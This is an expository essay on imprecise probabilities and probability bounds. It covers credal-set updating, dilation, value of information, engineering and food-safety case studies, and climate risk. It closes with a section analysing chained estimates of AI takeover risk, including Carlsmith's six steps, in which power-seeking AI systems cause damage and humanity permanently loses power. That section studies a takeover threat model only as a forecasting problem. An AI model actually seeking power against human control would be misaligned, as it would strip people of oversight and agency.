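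A therefore knows that his probability will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard says. An opponent can pay him 0.35 for a ticket worth 1 if A gets parole, then sell it back to him for 0.45 after the guard speaks. A is sure to lose 0.10. Ordinary updating never leads to a sure loss of this kind. A third rule in the paper, the Geometric rule, can also produce sure losses, and it leaves a vacuous range vacuous whatever the evidence.

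Another proposal discards any member that gave the evidence too low a probability. In Rinard's urn, suppose the threshold is 1% and someone reports ten green draws at once. Every member that started below about 1% for "all green" drops out, and the rest become practically certain of it. If the same ten draws arrive one by one, however, every member gives each draw a probability of at least 10%, so none drops out and the range stays at 0 to 1. Vallinder notes that under this rule the order of the evidence can also matter, and that the set can end up empty. *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* also restores learning with a small change to the rule, but the changed rule satisfies only a weaker form of coherence.

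### Evidence that widens the range

Ordinary updating can do something stranger than stand still. Toss a fair coin and, separately, a second coin whose chance of heads, b, could be anything from 0 to 1. You see neither result. A reliable witness tells you only that the two coins match. Then

P(first coin heads | match) = (½ × b) / (½ × b + ½ × (1 − b)) = b.

Since b could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that the fair coin landed heads has widened from exactly 1/2 to a range of 0 to 1. If the witness had reported a mismatch, the probability would be 1 − b, which has the same range. The range widens whichever report the witness gives, which statisticians call dilation.

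This can be read as a defect. If a range is an estimate of something, evidence ought to narrow it at least some of the time, but here you know before the witness speaks that you will end up knowing less. Tom doesn't have this problem. If he thinks the second coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, he says 1/2 both before and after the report.

On the other reading, the wide range is right, and Tom's 1/2 hides the fact that the report has tied the fair coin to one that nobody understands. Anyone who knew that b was 0.9 would now say 90%. Gong and Meng have a more natural example, a trial in which a fair draw gives one of two patients treatment I and the other treatment II. Before the draw, each patient has a probability of 1/2 of improving more than the other. That 1/2 comes from the draw, so it no longer applies once you know who got which treatment. The answer then depends on which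 treatment is better, and you have no idea which one is.

They also point out that the same extreme cannot follow both possible reports. If a match makes heads almost certain, a mismatch would have made it almost impossible. Someone who keeps only the two ranges loses this connection. They think dilation is troubling if the range is an estimate, but if the range represents a betting price, dilation only means that the person declines some bets.

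Declining can mean forgoing an expected gain, though. Suppose Ines can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the fair coin landed heads. Under the worst-case expectation rule, she would buy it before the report, when it is worth $50 to her. After the report, its worst-case expected value is zero, so she would refuse it. She would therefore pay up to $10 not to hear the witness before she chooses. Iskandar proves that information never has a negative value under this rule if the decision-maker can commit in advance to ignoring it. The report would therefore do Ines no harm if she could bind herself to buy the ticket whatever the witness says.

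### Which input to study first

So far the evidence has simply arrived. An assessor who has to pay for it can use the bounds to decide where to look. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, recommend pinching one input at a time, as Ferson did for the sea dike, and measure the benefit as

100% × (1 − width after pinching / width before).

The analyst can pinch an input to a single number, or to a precise distribution if it really varies. The analyst can also pinch an assumption about dependence. In one example, assuming that two quantities were independent narrowed the bounds on their sum by about as much as learning either quantity's exact distribution.

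The percentages need not add up to 100. If three factors each lie between 0 and 2, their product lies between 0 and 8. Fixing any one of them at 1 halves that range, so each factor scores 50%.

How much the range shrinks can also depend heavily on the value assumed for the input. If Ines fixes the alarm's failure probability at 0.01, her range for a leak shrinks by 90%. At 0.001 it shrinks by 99%, and at 0.1 by only 0.01%, because the upper limit does not move. Measured in orders of magnitude, the range shrinks by a third in every case. Ferson and Tucker recommend trying all the values an input could take. For the sea dike, pinching the factor for errors in the model removed between 41% and 60% of the uncertainty, wave height between 15% and 30%, and block thickness between 9% and 11%. These ranges do not overlap, so the order of the top three inputs was secure. The other three were too close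 to rank.

An input can be worth studying even if changing it would have little effect. The model-error factor ranked first for study, but the dike's reliability responded only weakly to it.

Pinching shows how much the range would narrow, but not whether anyone would then act differently. At the plant, even if the alarm's failure probability were known to be 0.01, the remaining range would still include the threshold for the $3,000 device. Only a failure probability below 0.003 would bring the whole range under the threshold. No result for the alarm alone could show that the device is worth buying.

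### What the answer is worth

For a single distribution, the value of perfect information is the expected result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the expected result of the best choice now. For a credal set, Iskandar distinguishes between the range of values found by applying this definition to each distribution in the set and the value of the information to someone who follows a particular rule, such as the worst-case expectation rule.

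Information can be worth more under the worst-case rule than under any single probability within the bounds. Suppose one position of a switch gains $1 and the other loses $1, and the probability that "left" is correct could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it is 1/2 expects to gain nothing now and $1 with perfect information, so the information is worth $1. It is worth less to anyone with a different probability, because they already have some idea which way to turn the switch. Under the worst-case rule, "left" and "right" each have a worst expected result of −$1. Perfect information guarantees a gain of $1, so it is worth $2.

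The extra dollar comes from judging each position by the distribution that is worst for it. "Left" and "right" each look bad because the other may be correct, but no single distribution makes both look bad. The gap disappears if the person may toss a fair coin to choose, since that guarantees an expected result of zero.

At the plant, the same rule gives Ines no reason to pay for research into the true probability of a leak. She will buy the device for $3,000, and she would still buy it in the worst case, where she learns that the probability is 1 in 1,000. Yet the research might show that she could save the $3,000. Across the distributions in her set, the value of learning the probability ranges from zero to about $2,910 a year, and with Tom's independent log-uniform inputs it is about $480. Under minimax regret, Ines would pay almost $3,000 to learn it.

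Iskandar's main example compares standard care with a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Twelve distributions reflect different choices of evidence about the treatment's effect and the patients' risks, and the credal set contains all their mixtures. Perfect information is worth £329 per patient under the reference distribution, but between £84 and £514 over the set. The worst-case rule gives £189. If research is worthwhile only when perfect information is worth more than £250 per patient, the reference distribution supports research, but the set doesn't determine whether to do it. It would if the threshold were below £84 or above £514.

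Checking only the twelve original distributions would have put the top of the range at £349. The £514 figure comes from a mixture of two of them, one favouring the new treatment and the other standard care. Under that mixture, the two options have equal expected results, so the current evidence favours neither.

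## What happened when assessors reported bounds

Before the August 2002 workshop in Albuquerque, the organisers gave participants small mathematical problems to find out whether the dispute over bounds had practical consequences. Ferson and colleagues explain that the dispute would be purely philosophical if people with very different views of probability agreed on the answers, but analysts would have to choose between the methods if the answers differed enough to change a decision.

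### The Sandia problems

The first problem in Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues (2004), in *Challenge problems*, is to say what is known about

y = (a + b)ᵃ

when a lies between 0.1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1, and knowing one tells you nothing about the other. The organisers gave no further information. They discouraged participants from adding assumptions and asked them to declare any they made.

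The largest value of y is 2, when a and b are both 1. Since y rises with b, the smallest value occurs at b = 0, where y equals aᵃ. This falls from 0.794 at a = 0.1 to 0.692 at about a = 0.37, then rises to 1 at a = 1. So y lies between 0.692 and 2.

Almost every paper that answered this problem gave that range, whether its authors worked with intervals, p-boxes or Walley's theory. The exceptions came from the way people calculated:

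| Calculation | Range for y |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.692 to 2 |
| Simple interval arithmetic | 0.1 to 2 |
| Trying only the endpoints of a and b | 0.794 to 2 |
| Random sampling | about 0.7 to 1.98 |

Simple interval arithmetic gives too wide a range because a appears twice in the formula. Two papers calculated y only at the endpoints and missed the dip in the middle. If a machine part breaks when y falls below 0.75, checking only the endpoints would make the part look safe when it might break. If the part breaks only below 0.5, simple interval arithmetic would wrongly suggest that it might break.

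A precise Bayesian who gave both inputs independent uniform distributions would put the chance that y exceeds 1.5 at about 8%, while the range allows any chance from 0 to 100%. But the best-known Bayesians at the workshop did not give this sort of answer. O'Hagan and Oakley answered one problem after adding information to it, so nobody could compare their result with the others. Cooke called the problems "bizarre" and declined to solve them.

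They complained partly that an analyst in a real assessment can go back to the engineers and ask what they know about a and b, but here there were no engineers to ask. Ferson and colleagues reply that analysts often have to work from published reports, or from the notes of someone they can no longer reach. They concede that the problems are poor models of a whole assessment, and defend them only as a test of how to represent and calculate with scanty information. That defence is reasonable, but it means the workshop could not test the Bayesian claim that good questioning makes such scanty information rare.

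### Where the bounds disagreed

In later problems, several equally credible sources gave ranges for the same input. In one, the four ranges for b were nested: 0.6 to 0.8, 0.4 to 0.85, 0.2 to 0.9, and 0 to 1. In another they conflicted, because one source said 0.1 to 0.4 while two others put b at 0.5 or higher. In a third, the sources for a conflicted too. Three teams gave these bounds on the expected value of y:

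| Sources | De Cooman and Troffaes | Ferson and Hajagos | Kozine and Utkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested for b | 0.96 to 1.80 | 0.84 to 1.89 | 0.93 to 1.84 |
| Conflicting for b | 0.69 to 2.00 | 0.83 to 1.73 | 0.93 to 1.52 |
| Conflicting for a and b | 0.69 to 2.00 | 0.95 to 1.25 | 1.19 to 1.24 |

In the last row, the widest range is about 24 times as wide as the narrowest. De Cooman and Troffaes kept only the values that all the sources allowed. If the sources had no values in common, they kept everything from the lowest value to the highest, so conflict made their range wider. Ferson and Hajagos averaged the sources, as if each had an equal chance of being right, and their range became narrower. Kozine and Utkin also took a kind of average, but they weighted the sources by credibility and chose the weights themselves.

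All three teams reported bounds and wanted to avoid unsupported precision. But someone who saw only "0.95 to 1.25" would not know that the sources contradicted each other. The choice of method for combining the experts' judgments can therefore hide ignorance as thoroughly as Tom's choice of a distribution. Cooke objected that nobody could sensibly choose a method without knowing where the ranges came from.

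Another disagreement, which is harder to excuse, arose over a problem with only one source for each input. Again a was between 0.1 and 1, but b now followed a lognormal distribution. The logarithm of b had a mean somewhere between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. O'Hagan doubted that an engineer would ever know a distribution's shape without knowing its parameters. The organisers answered that this is common in nuclear safety, where analysts assume a standard shape for the working life of a component and then estimate the parameters from data.

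The upper limit on the expected value of y is easy to check. When a = 1, y is simply 1 + b, and the expected value of b is largest when both parameters are at their upper limits. The limit is therefore

1 + exp(1 + 0.5²/2) = 4.08.

De Cooman and Troffaes gave 4.08. Ferson and Hajagos gave 4.42, which is wider than necessary but safe. Helton and colleagues gave 3.7, and Kozine and Utkin gave 1.11. Two of the four teams had excluded values that the problem allowed, even though they were specialists working on a formula with two inputs. The workshop summary suggests several possible causes, including that some teams cut off the distribution's long upper tail, but does not settle the matter. Bounds are guaranteed to contain every permitted answer only if the calculation behind them is correct.

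Sampling caused a similar problem in the last exercise, which asked how much the rhythm of a regular force amplifies the movement of a weight on a spring. Helton and colleagues drew 50 distributions from those that fitted the information, which suggested that amplification by more than a factor of four was very unlikely. Other teams' bounds allowed it a probability of about 10%. When Helton's team drew closer to 1,000 distributions, their results spread out towards the other teams' bounds. A sample of permitted distributions can miss the extreme ones, which often matter most in a risk assessment.

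### What the workshop agreed on

The teams agreed much more closely on whole distributions than on expected values. Where Ferson and colleagues could compare the numbers, most teams' bounds matched to two or three decimal places. The summary also reports wide agreement that the less analysts know about a quantity, the less able they are to describe it with a precise distribution. But it adds that many probabilists did not share this view, and that the people who chose to attend may have been unusually sympathetic to bounds.

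The workshop did not settle whether the answers were useful. Oberkampf and colleagues had deliberately posed the problems without a decision attached, partly because analysts in some fields have to keep their science separate from its political consequences. One participant, Yakov Ben-Haim, refused on principle to solve the problems without a decision, arguing that nobody can usefully model uncertainty apart from the decision the model is for.

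### Designing a pressure vessel

Engineers can test which of two methods is more useful by designing the same object with each and comparing the results. *Managing Uncertainty in Engineering Design using Imprecise Probabilities* (Aughenbaugh, 2006) proposed judging a method by the quality of the designs it leads to, minus the cost of designing and of building and using the uncertainty model. Including the cost matters because a p-box usually takes more work than a single distribution.

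In computer trials published the same year, he and Christiaan Paredis compared two methods of designing a pressure vessel from a few measurements of the material's strength. One method fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the measurements and treated it as exact. The other used a p-box that allowed for the small sample. When the imprecision was large, the p-box led to better designs on average.

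A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a steel's strength follows a bell curve, but the designer has tested only three pieces. She fits a curve to the three results and makes the vessel's wall just thick enough that, according to the curve, only 1 vessel in 1,000 will burst. Sometimes the three results are close together by chance, so she underestimates how much the steel varies and makes the wall too thin. Averaged over all the samples she might have drawn, the chance of bursting is 5.8%, or 58 times what she intended. With 30 test pieces, it is about 0.25%, much closer to her target.

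A designer with a p-box allows for the possibility that the steel varies more than the three sampled pieces did, and so chooses a thicker wall than a designer with a single distribution would. The thicker wall costs a little more every time but occasionally prevents a burst, so it is worthwhile when bursts are expensive and samples are small. As the sample grows, the p-box narrows and the two designs become more alike.

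This is good evidence against treating a fitted curve as the truth, but a careful Bayesian wouldn't do that either. With a standard default prior, the Bayesian prediction for the next piece of steel is a curve with much heavier tails, and a designer who used it would hit the target of 1 in 1,000 on average. But with three test pieces, she would have to assume a strength almost 26 sample standard deviations below the average, which for many materials would be less than zero. She would conclude that she needed more tests, much as Ines would from a very wide range.

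The p-box designer also needs a decision rule, so the success in the trials belongs to the p-box and the rule together.

### Bounds as a check on a decision

Analysts can also use bounds to test a decision based on best guesses. Aughenbaugh and Paredis (2007), in *Probability Bounds Analysis as a general approach to sensitivity analysis*, compare this with the usual practice of varying one uncertain input at a time to see whether the best choice changes. Analysts often draw the results as a "tornado diagram", with one horizontal bar for each input and the longest at the top. If no bar crosses the line where the best choice changes, they regard the decision as secure.

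Varying one estimate at a time can miss a serious risk. At the chemical plant, a natural best guess for the probability of each of the three steps is 0.01, the middle of the engineers' range on a log scale. The probability of a leak is then 1 in a million, and the $3,000 shut-off device is not worth buying. Raising any one of the three probabilities to its limit of 0.1 makes a leak a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is still below the threshold of 1 in 33,000, so the tornado diagram would show the decision as secure. But if two of them are 0.1, the probability of a leak is 1 in 10,000 and the device is worth buying.

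Probability bounds analysis varies all the inputs together, so it can't miss a case like this if the input ranges are right. Aughenbaugh and Paredis warn that the standard software ensures this by sometimes making the bounds too wide, which can cause "false alarms" about decisions that are secure. They also say analysts should compare two designs under the same conditions, such as the same unknown temperature. Otherwise the two designs' ranges may overlap even when one design is clearly better, as they did for the plant with the extra alarm.

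For this purpose, the user can treat a wide range as provisional. If the whole range favours one design, she can stop the analysis. If it doesn't, she has learned that the decision depended on her best guesses.

### Food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on risks in food. Its 2018 guidance lets assessors give their overall uncertainty as a bounded probability, such as "at least 95% certain". Since 2019, EFSA has recommended that they express uncertainty as an exact or approximate probability. Raices Cruz, Troffaes and Sahlin argue in *A suggestion for the quantification of precise and bounded probability* that approximate probabilities are acceptable because they can be enough for a decision, and because experts who can't agree on an exact figure may still agree on a limit.

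EFSA's guidance describes probability bounds analysis but does not explain how to update bounded probabilities when data arrive. Raices Cruz and colleagues suggest robust Bayesian analysis for this, and try it on an assessment of aluminium in chocolate and cocoa by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. The aim is to estimate how many German children between six months and five years old take in more aluminium from these products than the tolerable weekly amount of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight.

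The risk model multiplies the amount of each product a child eats by the product's aluminium content, then adds the results for seven products. The data on eating habits came from 2001 and 2002, so experts had to estimate how consumption had changed by 2017. With a single set of priors, the analysis gave a 98% probability that fewer than 5 children in 10,000 exceed the limit. With a range of priors, it gave at least a 98% probability that fewer than 120 in 10,000 do.

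The second figure is 24 times the first, although the data are the same, because the priors were allowed to vary so widely. The highest prior guess for the typical concentration of aluminium in a product was about 150 times the lowest, and for the typical amount eaten it was about 400 times the lowest. Each prior guess counts as much as five measurements in the model, so data gradually outweigh it. After 20 measurements of a product, the highest estimate of its typical aluminium concentration would be 2.7 times the lowest, and after 95 measurements it would be 1.3 times the lowest.

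Raices Cruz and colleagues chose these ranges to illustrate the method, and the figure of 120 comes from the top of both. So the example shows how much the answer would change for someone who took such extreme priors seriously, not that the precise analysis was overconfident by a factor of 24. An expert with good reason to reject those priors could lower the figure.

The usefulness of the wider result depends on what percentage of children an authority would accept above the limit. If the authority would act only when more than 2% exceed the limit, both analyses suggest taking no action, and the bounded one gives a stronger reason because it does not rely on one prior. If the authority would act at 0.1%, the precise analysis still suggests taking no action, but the bounded one leaves open whether to act.

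According to Raices Cruz and colleagues, a wide gap between the lower and upper probability in EFSA's approach may mean that the experts know little, or only that somebody asked them for rough limits to save time. More questioning would help only in the second case, so the assessors need to say which they mean.

The United States Environmental Protection Agency had earlier used both probability bounds analysis and Monte Carlo simulation in its assessment of the Housatonic River in Massachusetts, which a General Electric plant had polluted with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. When an agency publishes both, the public and the polluter can see how much of the simulated result depends on the distributions the agency chose. Picard and Vander Wiel, in *Imprecise Probability Methods for Weapons UQ*, also find bounds attractive for certifying nuclear weapons, partly for the practical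 reason that outside experts examine such work so closely.

### Climate tipping points and sea level

A lower bound can be more useful than an upper one. In 2009 Elmar Kriegler and colleagues published a survey of 43 scientists on five possible upheavals in the climate system, including the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. The scientists gave ranges of probability, many of them wide. Kriegler's team still concluded that the probability of triggering at least one of the five was at least 16% if the world warmed by 2 to 4°C above its 2000 temperature, and at least 56% if it warmed by more.

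Asking whether at least one event will happen helps, because the probability of that cannot be lower than the probability of the most likely event. If each of five events has a probability of at least 10%, the probability that one or more will happen is at least 10% however the events are related, and at least 41% if they are independent. So the lower limit for the group can be high enough to matter even when the individual ranges are wide. Anyone who would pay to avoid a 10% risk of such an upheaval doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 16% or 90%. The lower bound is still only as reliable as the judgement of the scientists who supplied it.

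Sea level presents the opposite problem, because people who build near the coast mostly need an upper limit. The IPCC's sixth assessment report, published in 2021, used p-boxes to combine projections from different methods. Where the methods disagreed, the report took the outer edges of their ranges instead of averaging them. Under very high emissions, it projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, counting only processes assessed with at least medium confidence. Including poorly understood ways in which ice sheets might collapse raised the top of the range to 1.6 metres. The report added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

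Robert Kopp and colleagues explained in 2023 that this presentation was a response to how earlier projections had been used. When regional planners reduced a global assessment to a few simple figures, the uncertainty that scientists could not quantify tended to get lost. Publishing two ranges makes that uncertainty easier to keep. The builder of a beach café can plan with the first range, while the designer of a nuclear power station has good reason to look at the second. A single averaged distribution would have hidden this choice from both. Someone still has to judge which range a project calls for, since that can't be read off the p-boxes.

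### When a wide range was enough

Whether a range helped depended on the decision to be made, not on its width alone. The range for the tipping points was wide, but its lower end was high enough to support action. The result for aluminium would be enough for an authority with a tolerance of 2% but useless to one with a tolerance of 0.1%. The Sandia range for y was much narrower than either in relative terms, but it could not help anyone because nobody had a decision to base on it.

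It mattered more whether the evidence could constrain the end of the range on which the decision depended. Three steel samples could not do this for the pressure vessel, but the p-box still helped because the designer could pay for a thicker wall. A wide range is easier to accept when a cheap precaution is available, but there is none when every option is dangerous, as with a satellite that might have to move.

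It also matters who set the limits and how. The range of priors for aluminium was an illustration, and the Sandia teams got very different ranges from the same conflicting sources. Users can judge such ranges only if they know what would make them narrower. In *Uncertainty* (2014), a set of slides for a meeting of the US government's biosecurity advisers, Ferson recommends that people who find bounds too wide add whatever information is missing. If there is none, he asks, "do you want to mislead people?"

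In his slides, he also criticises bounds that leave out known frequencies or connections between inputs. He calls this "saying less than you know" and labels it cowardice. When bounds don't settle a decision, he advises either studying the inputs that matter most or choosing on other grounds. If the decision cannot wait for the research, the second option can be the only one left.

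## Estimates of AI takeover built from a chain of uncertain steps

An AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take power away from humanity, has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. Analysts have instead split the event into steps, as the plant's engineers did with the leak, and multiplied the probabilities of those steps.

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had a draft ready by April 2021. He asked whether six things would all happen by 2070, and gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

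1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their own situation (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
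5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%. In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a forum post about the draft, Carlsmith called this a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate". He later raised it to above 10%. The original figures are now mostly of historical interest, but a dozen reviewers published their own figures for the same argument, which makes it a good test of what happens when people multiply uncertain steps.

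### Two ranges from the same reviews

Open Philanthropy sent the reviewers a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asking for rough probabilities. It acknowledged that some of the claims were imprecise, but argued that even rough numbers are better than words such as "plausible" or "significant risk".

The totals ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI researcher Nate Soares. In between, Ben Garfinkel gave 0.4%, Christian Tarsney 3.5%, Neel Nanda 9% and Eli Lifland 30%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low.

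Carlsmith and nine of the reviewers gave a figure for every step. These are the lowest and highest figures among the ten:

| Step | Carlsmith | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are feasible | 65% | 25% | 90% | 3.6 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 0.1% | 80% | 800 |
| 4. Very damaging failures | 65% | 10% | 90% | 9 |
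| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 190 |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 2 |
| **Product** | 5.1% | 1 in 80 million | 54% | 43 million |

Multiplying each person's own six figures gives results from about 1 in 4.5 million (Thorstad) to 44% (Daniel Kokotajlo). Multiplying the lowest figure for each step, and then the highest, as Ines did for the leak, gives a range from 1 in 80 million to 54%. The ratio of the top to the bottom is about 22 times as large in the second range as in the first.

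Nobody holds the view at either end of this wider range. The lower end combines Leopold Aschenbrenner's doubts about when the systems will arrive, Thorstad's doubts about whether alignment is hard, and an anonymous engineer's doubts about whether failures will be very damaging. The engineer put the chance of such failures at only 10%, partly because early warnings would lead people to correct the systems, but put the chance of humanity losing power at 90% if the failures happened anyway. The lower end keeps the engineer's 10% but replaces the 90% with Thorstad's 0.5%.

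Ines could avoid this by treating each person's six figures as one member of a credal set, which would give her the narrower range. The wider range is right only if she thinks any answer to one step is compatible with any answer to the others.

Neither range includes Soares's 77%. He did not give separate figures for the last three steps, so he is not among the ten. The highest and lowest opinions in a small group are not guaranteed to bound anything, even the opinions of other experts.

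### Does splitting the event lower the estimate?

Several reviewers suspected that multiplying a chain of steps had made the answer too low. In the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised by his own 0.4% and would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's figures for the steps multiply to 44%, but he put the total risk at 65%.

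People call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, or may be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and got about 2%. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown he is stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should rise.

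The forecasting company Good Judgment later put Carlsmith's questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. One of them gave probabilities for the six steps that multiply to 0.007% but stated an overall probability of 5%, about 700 times as high. After the group discussed the questions and updated its forecasts, the median probabilities for the steps multiplied to 0.2%, while the median overall probability was 1%. Using medians could explain some of that gap, because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

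A chain can also leave out routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith said he might add a percentage point or two for takeovers that did not fit his steps exactly. He still wanted to split claims into parts, and pointed out in a reply on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* that someone who judges the whole event at once can overlook how many things have to happen first. He also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer steps.

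This is a reason to ask forecasters for the total probability as well as the probability of each step. If their total differs from the product of the steps by a factor of 700, they have made a mistake or have in mind a route to takeover that the chain omits, and a range calculated from the steps alone would hide that.

### Froolow's simulation

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a chain based on Carlsmith's. The questions set no deadline and assumed that advanced AI already existed. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

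Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. About 51% of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow's best single estimate was 1.6%, and the main conclusion was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The low results come from multiplying the probabilities of the steps, since one low probability pulls the product down and no high one can make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a final step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

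Froolow argued that "means are misleading", using an example from a debate about alien life. If God tossed a coin and created 10 billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average would be 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find an empty sky, because there would be a 50% chance of no civilisations.

The example does not carry over to a decision about AI. The chance that the sky is empty is the chance that the number of civilisations is zero, which can't be worked out from the average number. But to find the chance of a catastrophe, we have to average the possible chances, as Tom did for the valve from the bad batch. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 49%, the chance of a catastrophe is 25%.

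Froolow's 1.6% is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, we convert each of the n probabilities to odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability. For risks of 1% and 49%, it gives 9%. If a precaution is worth buying whenever the risk is above 10%, a government that used this average would refuse it, although the true chance is 25%.

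The ordinary average of Froolow's simulated results was 9.6%. Suppose a safety programme would certainly prevent a takeover and is worth its cost if the risk is above 3%. In just over half of the simulations, the risk is too low to justify the cost. A government that has to decide today should still fund the programme, because the average benefit is more than three times the cost.

As with Tom's valve, the spread matters again if the government can wait and learn more. Froolow recommended spending much more on research into whether the risk is high or low, and this advice does not depend on the 1.6%.

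### Mixing optimists with pessimists

Even the 9.6% is probably too low as a summary of what the 42 people thought. When Froolow multiplied each person's own answers together, the average was 17.3%. Drawing each step's probability from a different person roughly halved that average.

The same thing happens with Carlsmith and the nine reviewers. When we multiply each person's own probabilities for the steps, the ten products average 10.6%, but the average falls to 5.6% if we draw each step's probability at random from the ten people's estimates.

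A commenter on Froolow's post gave an extreme example in which one person assigns a 10% probability to each of six steps and another assigns 99%. Multiplying the steps gives totals of 1 in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program instead picks one of the two people's estimates at random for each step, the average total falls to 2.6%, because most of the simulated forecasts use the 10% estimate for at least two or three steps.

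The right calculation depends on why the two disagree. If they reached each answer separately, mixing their answers makes sense. But if one trusts people to notice and fix dangerous technology and the other does not, that difference affects several steps, and it would be odd to think the first is right about step 3 and the second about step 4. Froolow replied that the correlations between the survey answers were mostly modest, but agreed that any critical flaw in the essay was likely to be here.

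### Spreading probability over the experts

In 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander published an interactive version of Carlsmith's model. They fitted a smooth curve to the reviewers' answers for each step, and the program multiplied the curves. With one choice of settings, the result implies a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1% and a 10% chance that they would put it above 15%.

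They also tested the effect of increasing the uncertainty around Carlsmith's own figures. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. They concluded that the fall is an illusion for anyone who wants to know the probability of a catastrophe, and noted that the opposite view would paradoxically mean that people become safer by knowing less.

Whether uncertainty seems to lower or raise the risk also depends on the wording of the steps. Suppose an event needs two independent steps, each with a probability of either 20% or 80%, and nobody knows which. The event's probability is 4% in one of the four equally likely cases, 16% in two and 64% in the last. The mean is 25%, the same as if each step were known to be 50%, but the median is only 16%. Judged by the median, uncertainty seems to lower the risk from 25% to 16% if the event is a takeover, but to raise it from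 75% to 84% if the event is humanity's survival. Soares prefers to list the steps needed for survival, because he thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

The model treats the steps as unrelated, so it also combines optimists' answers at some steps with pessimists' answers at others. Five of the ten people who answered every step have totals above 4%, well above the 1% in the middle of the fitted curve. A single answer of 0.1% at step 3 considerably widens that step's curve.

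Users of the model can assign weights to each reviewer and to broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. This makes the judgements explicit, but someone still has to make them. The curve depends on how many people hold each view, which depends partly on whom Open Philanthropy invited.

A credal set does not weight views by how many people hold them, so a single person can change its bounds. Removing Thorstad raises the lowest of the ten people's totals from 1 in 4.5 million to 0.4%, a factor of about 18,000, but raises the average only from 10.6% to 11.8%. Anyone who reports bounds therefore has to decide whether the evidence allows Thorstad's view, a decision that barely affects the average.

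Martin, Chrisman and Englander seem to accept part of both positions. They doubt that anyone could defend a decision based on one combined probability when experts disagree so much. But they say that someone who has to decide can use the mean.

### How far apart the surveys are

Larger surveys have not narrowed the disagreement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, paid superforecasters and experts to discuss such risks for months and try to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

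| Group | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| College graduates asked for a percentage | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates asked for "1 in X" | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| AI researchers, 2022 | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines reach a high level of intelligence | 5% |
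| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI does not do what its users intended | 30% |

The two answers from college graduates differ by a factor of 600,000. The second version of the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. According to titotal, people had probably anchored on the numbers the question brought to mind. At least one of the two figures must be wrong by a factor of hundreds, so a range that covered only the answers to one version could be far from the true probability.

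Public statements have become more alarmed since then. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that estimate from a leading researcher at the AI company Anthropic, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) described growing public interest in p(doom), the popular name for a person's estimate of the probability of such a disaster.

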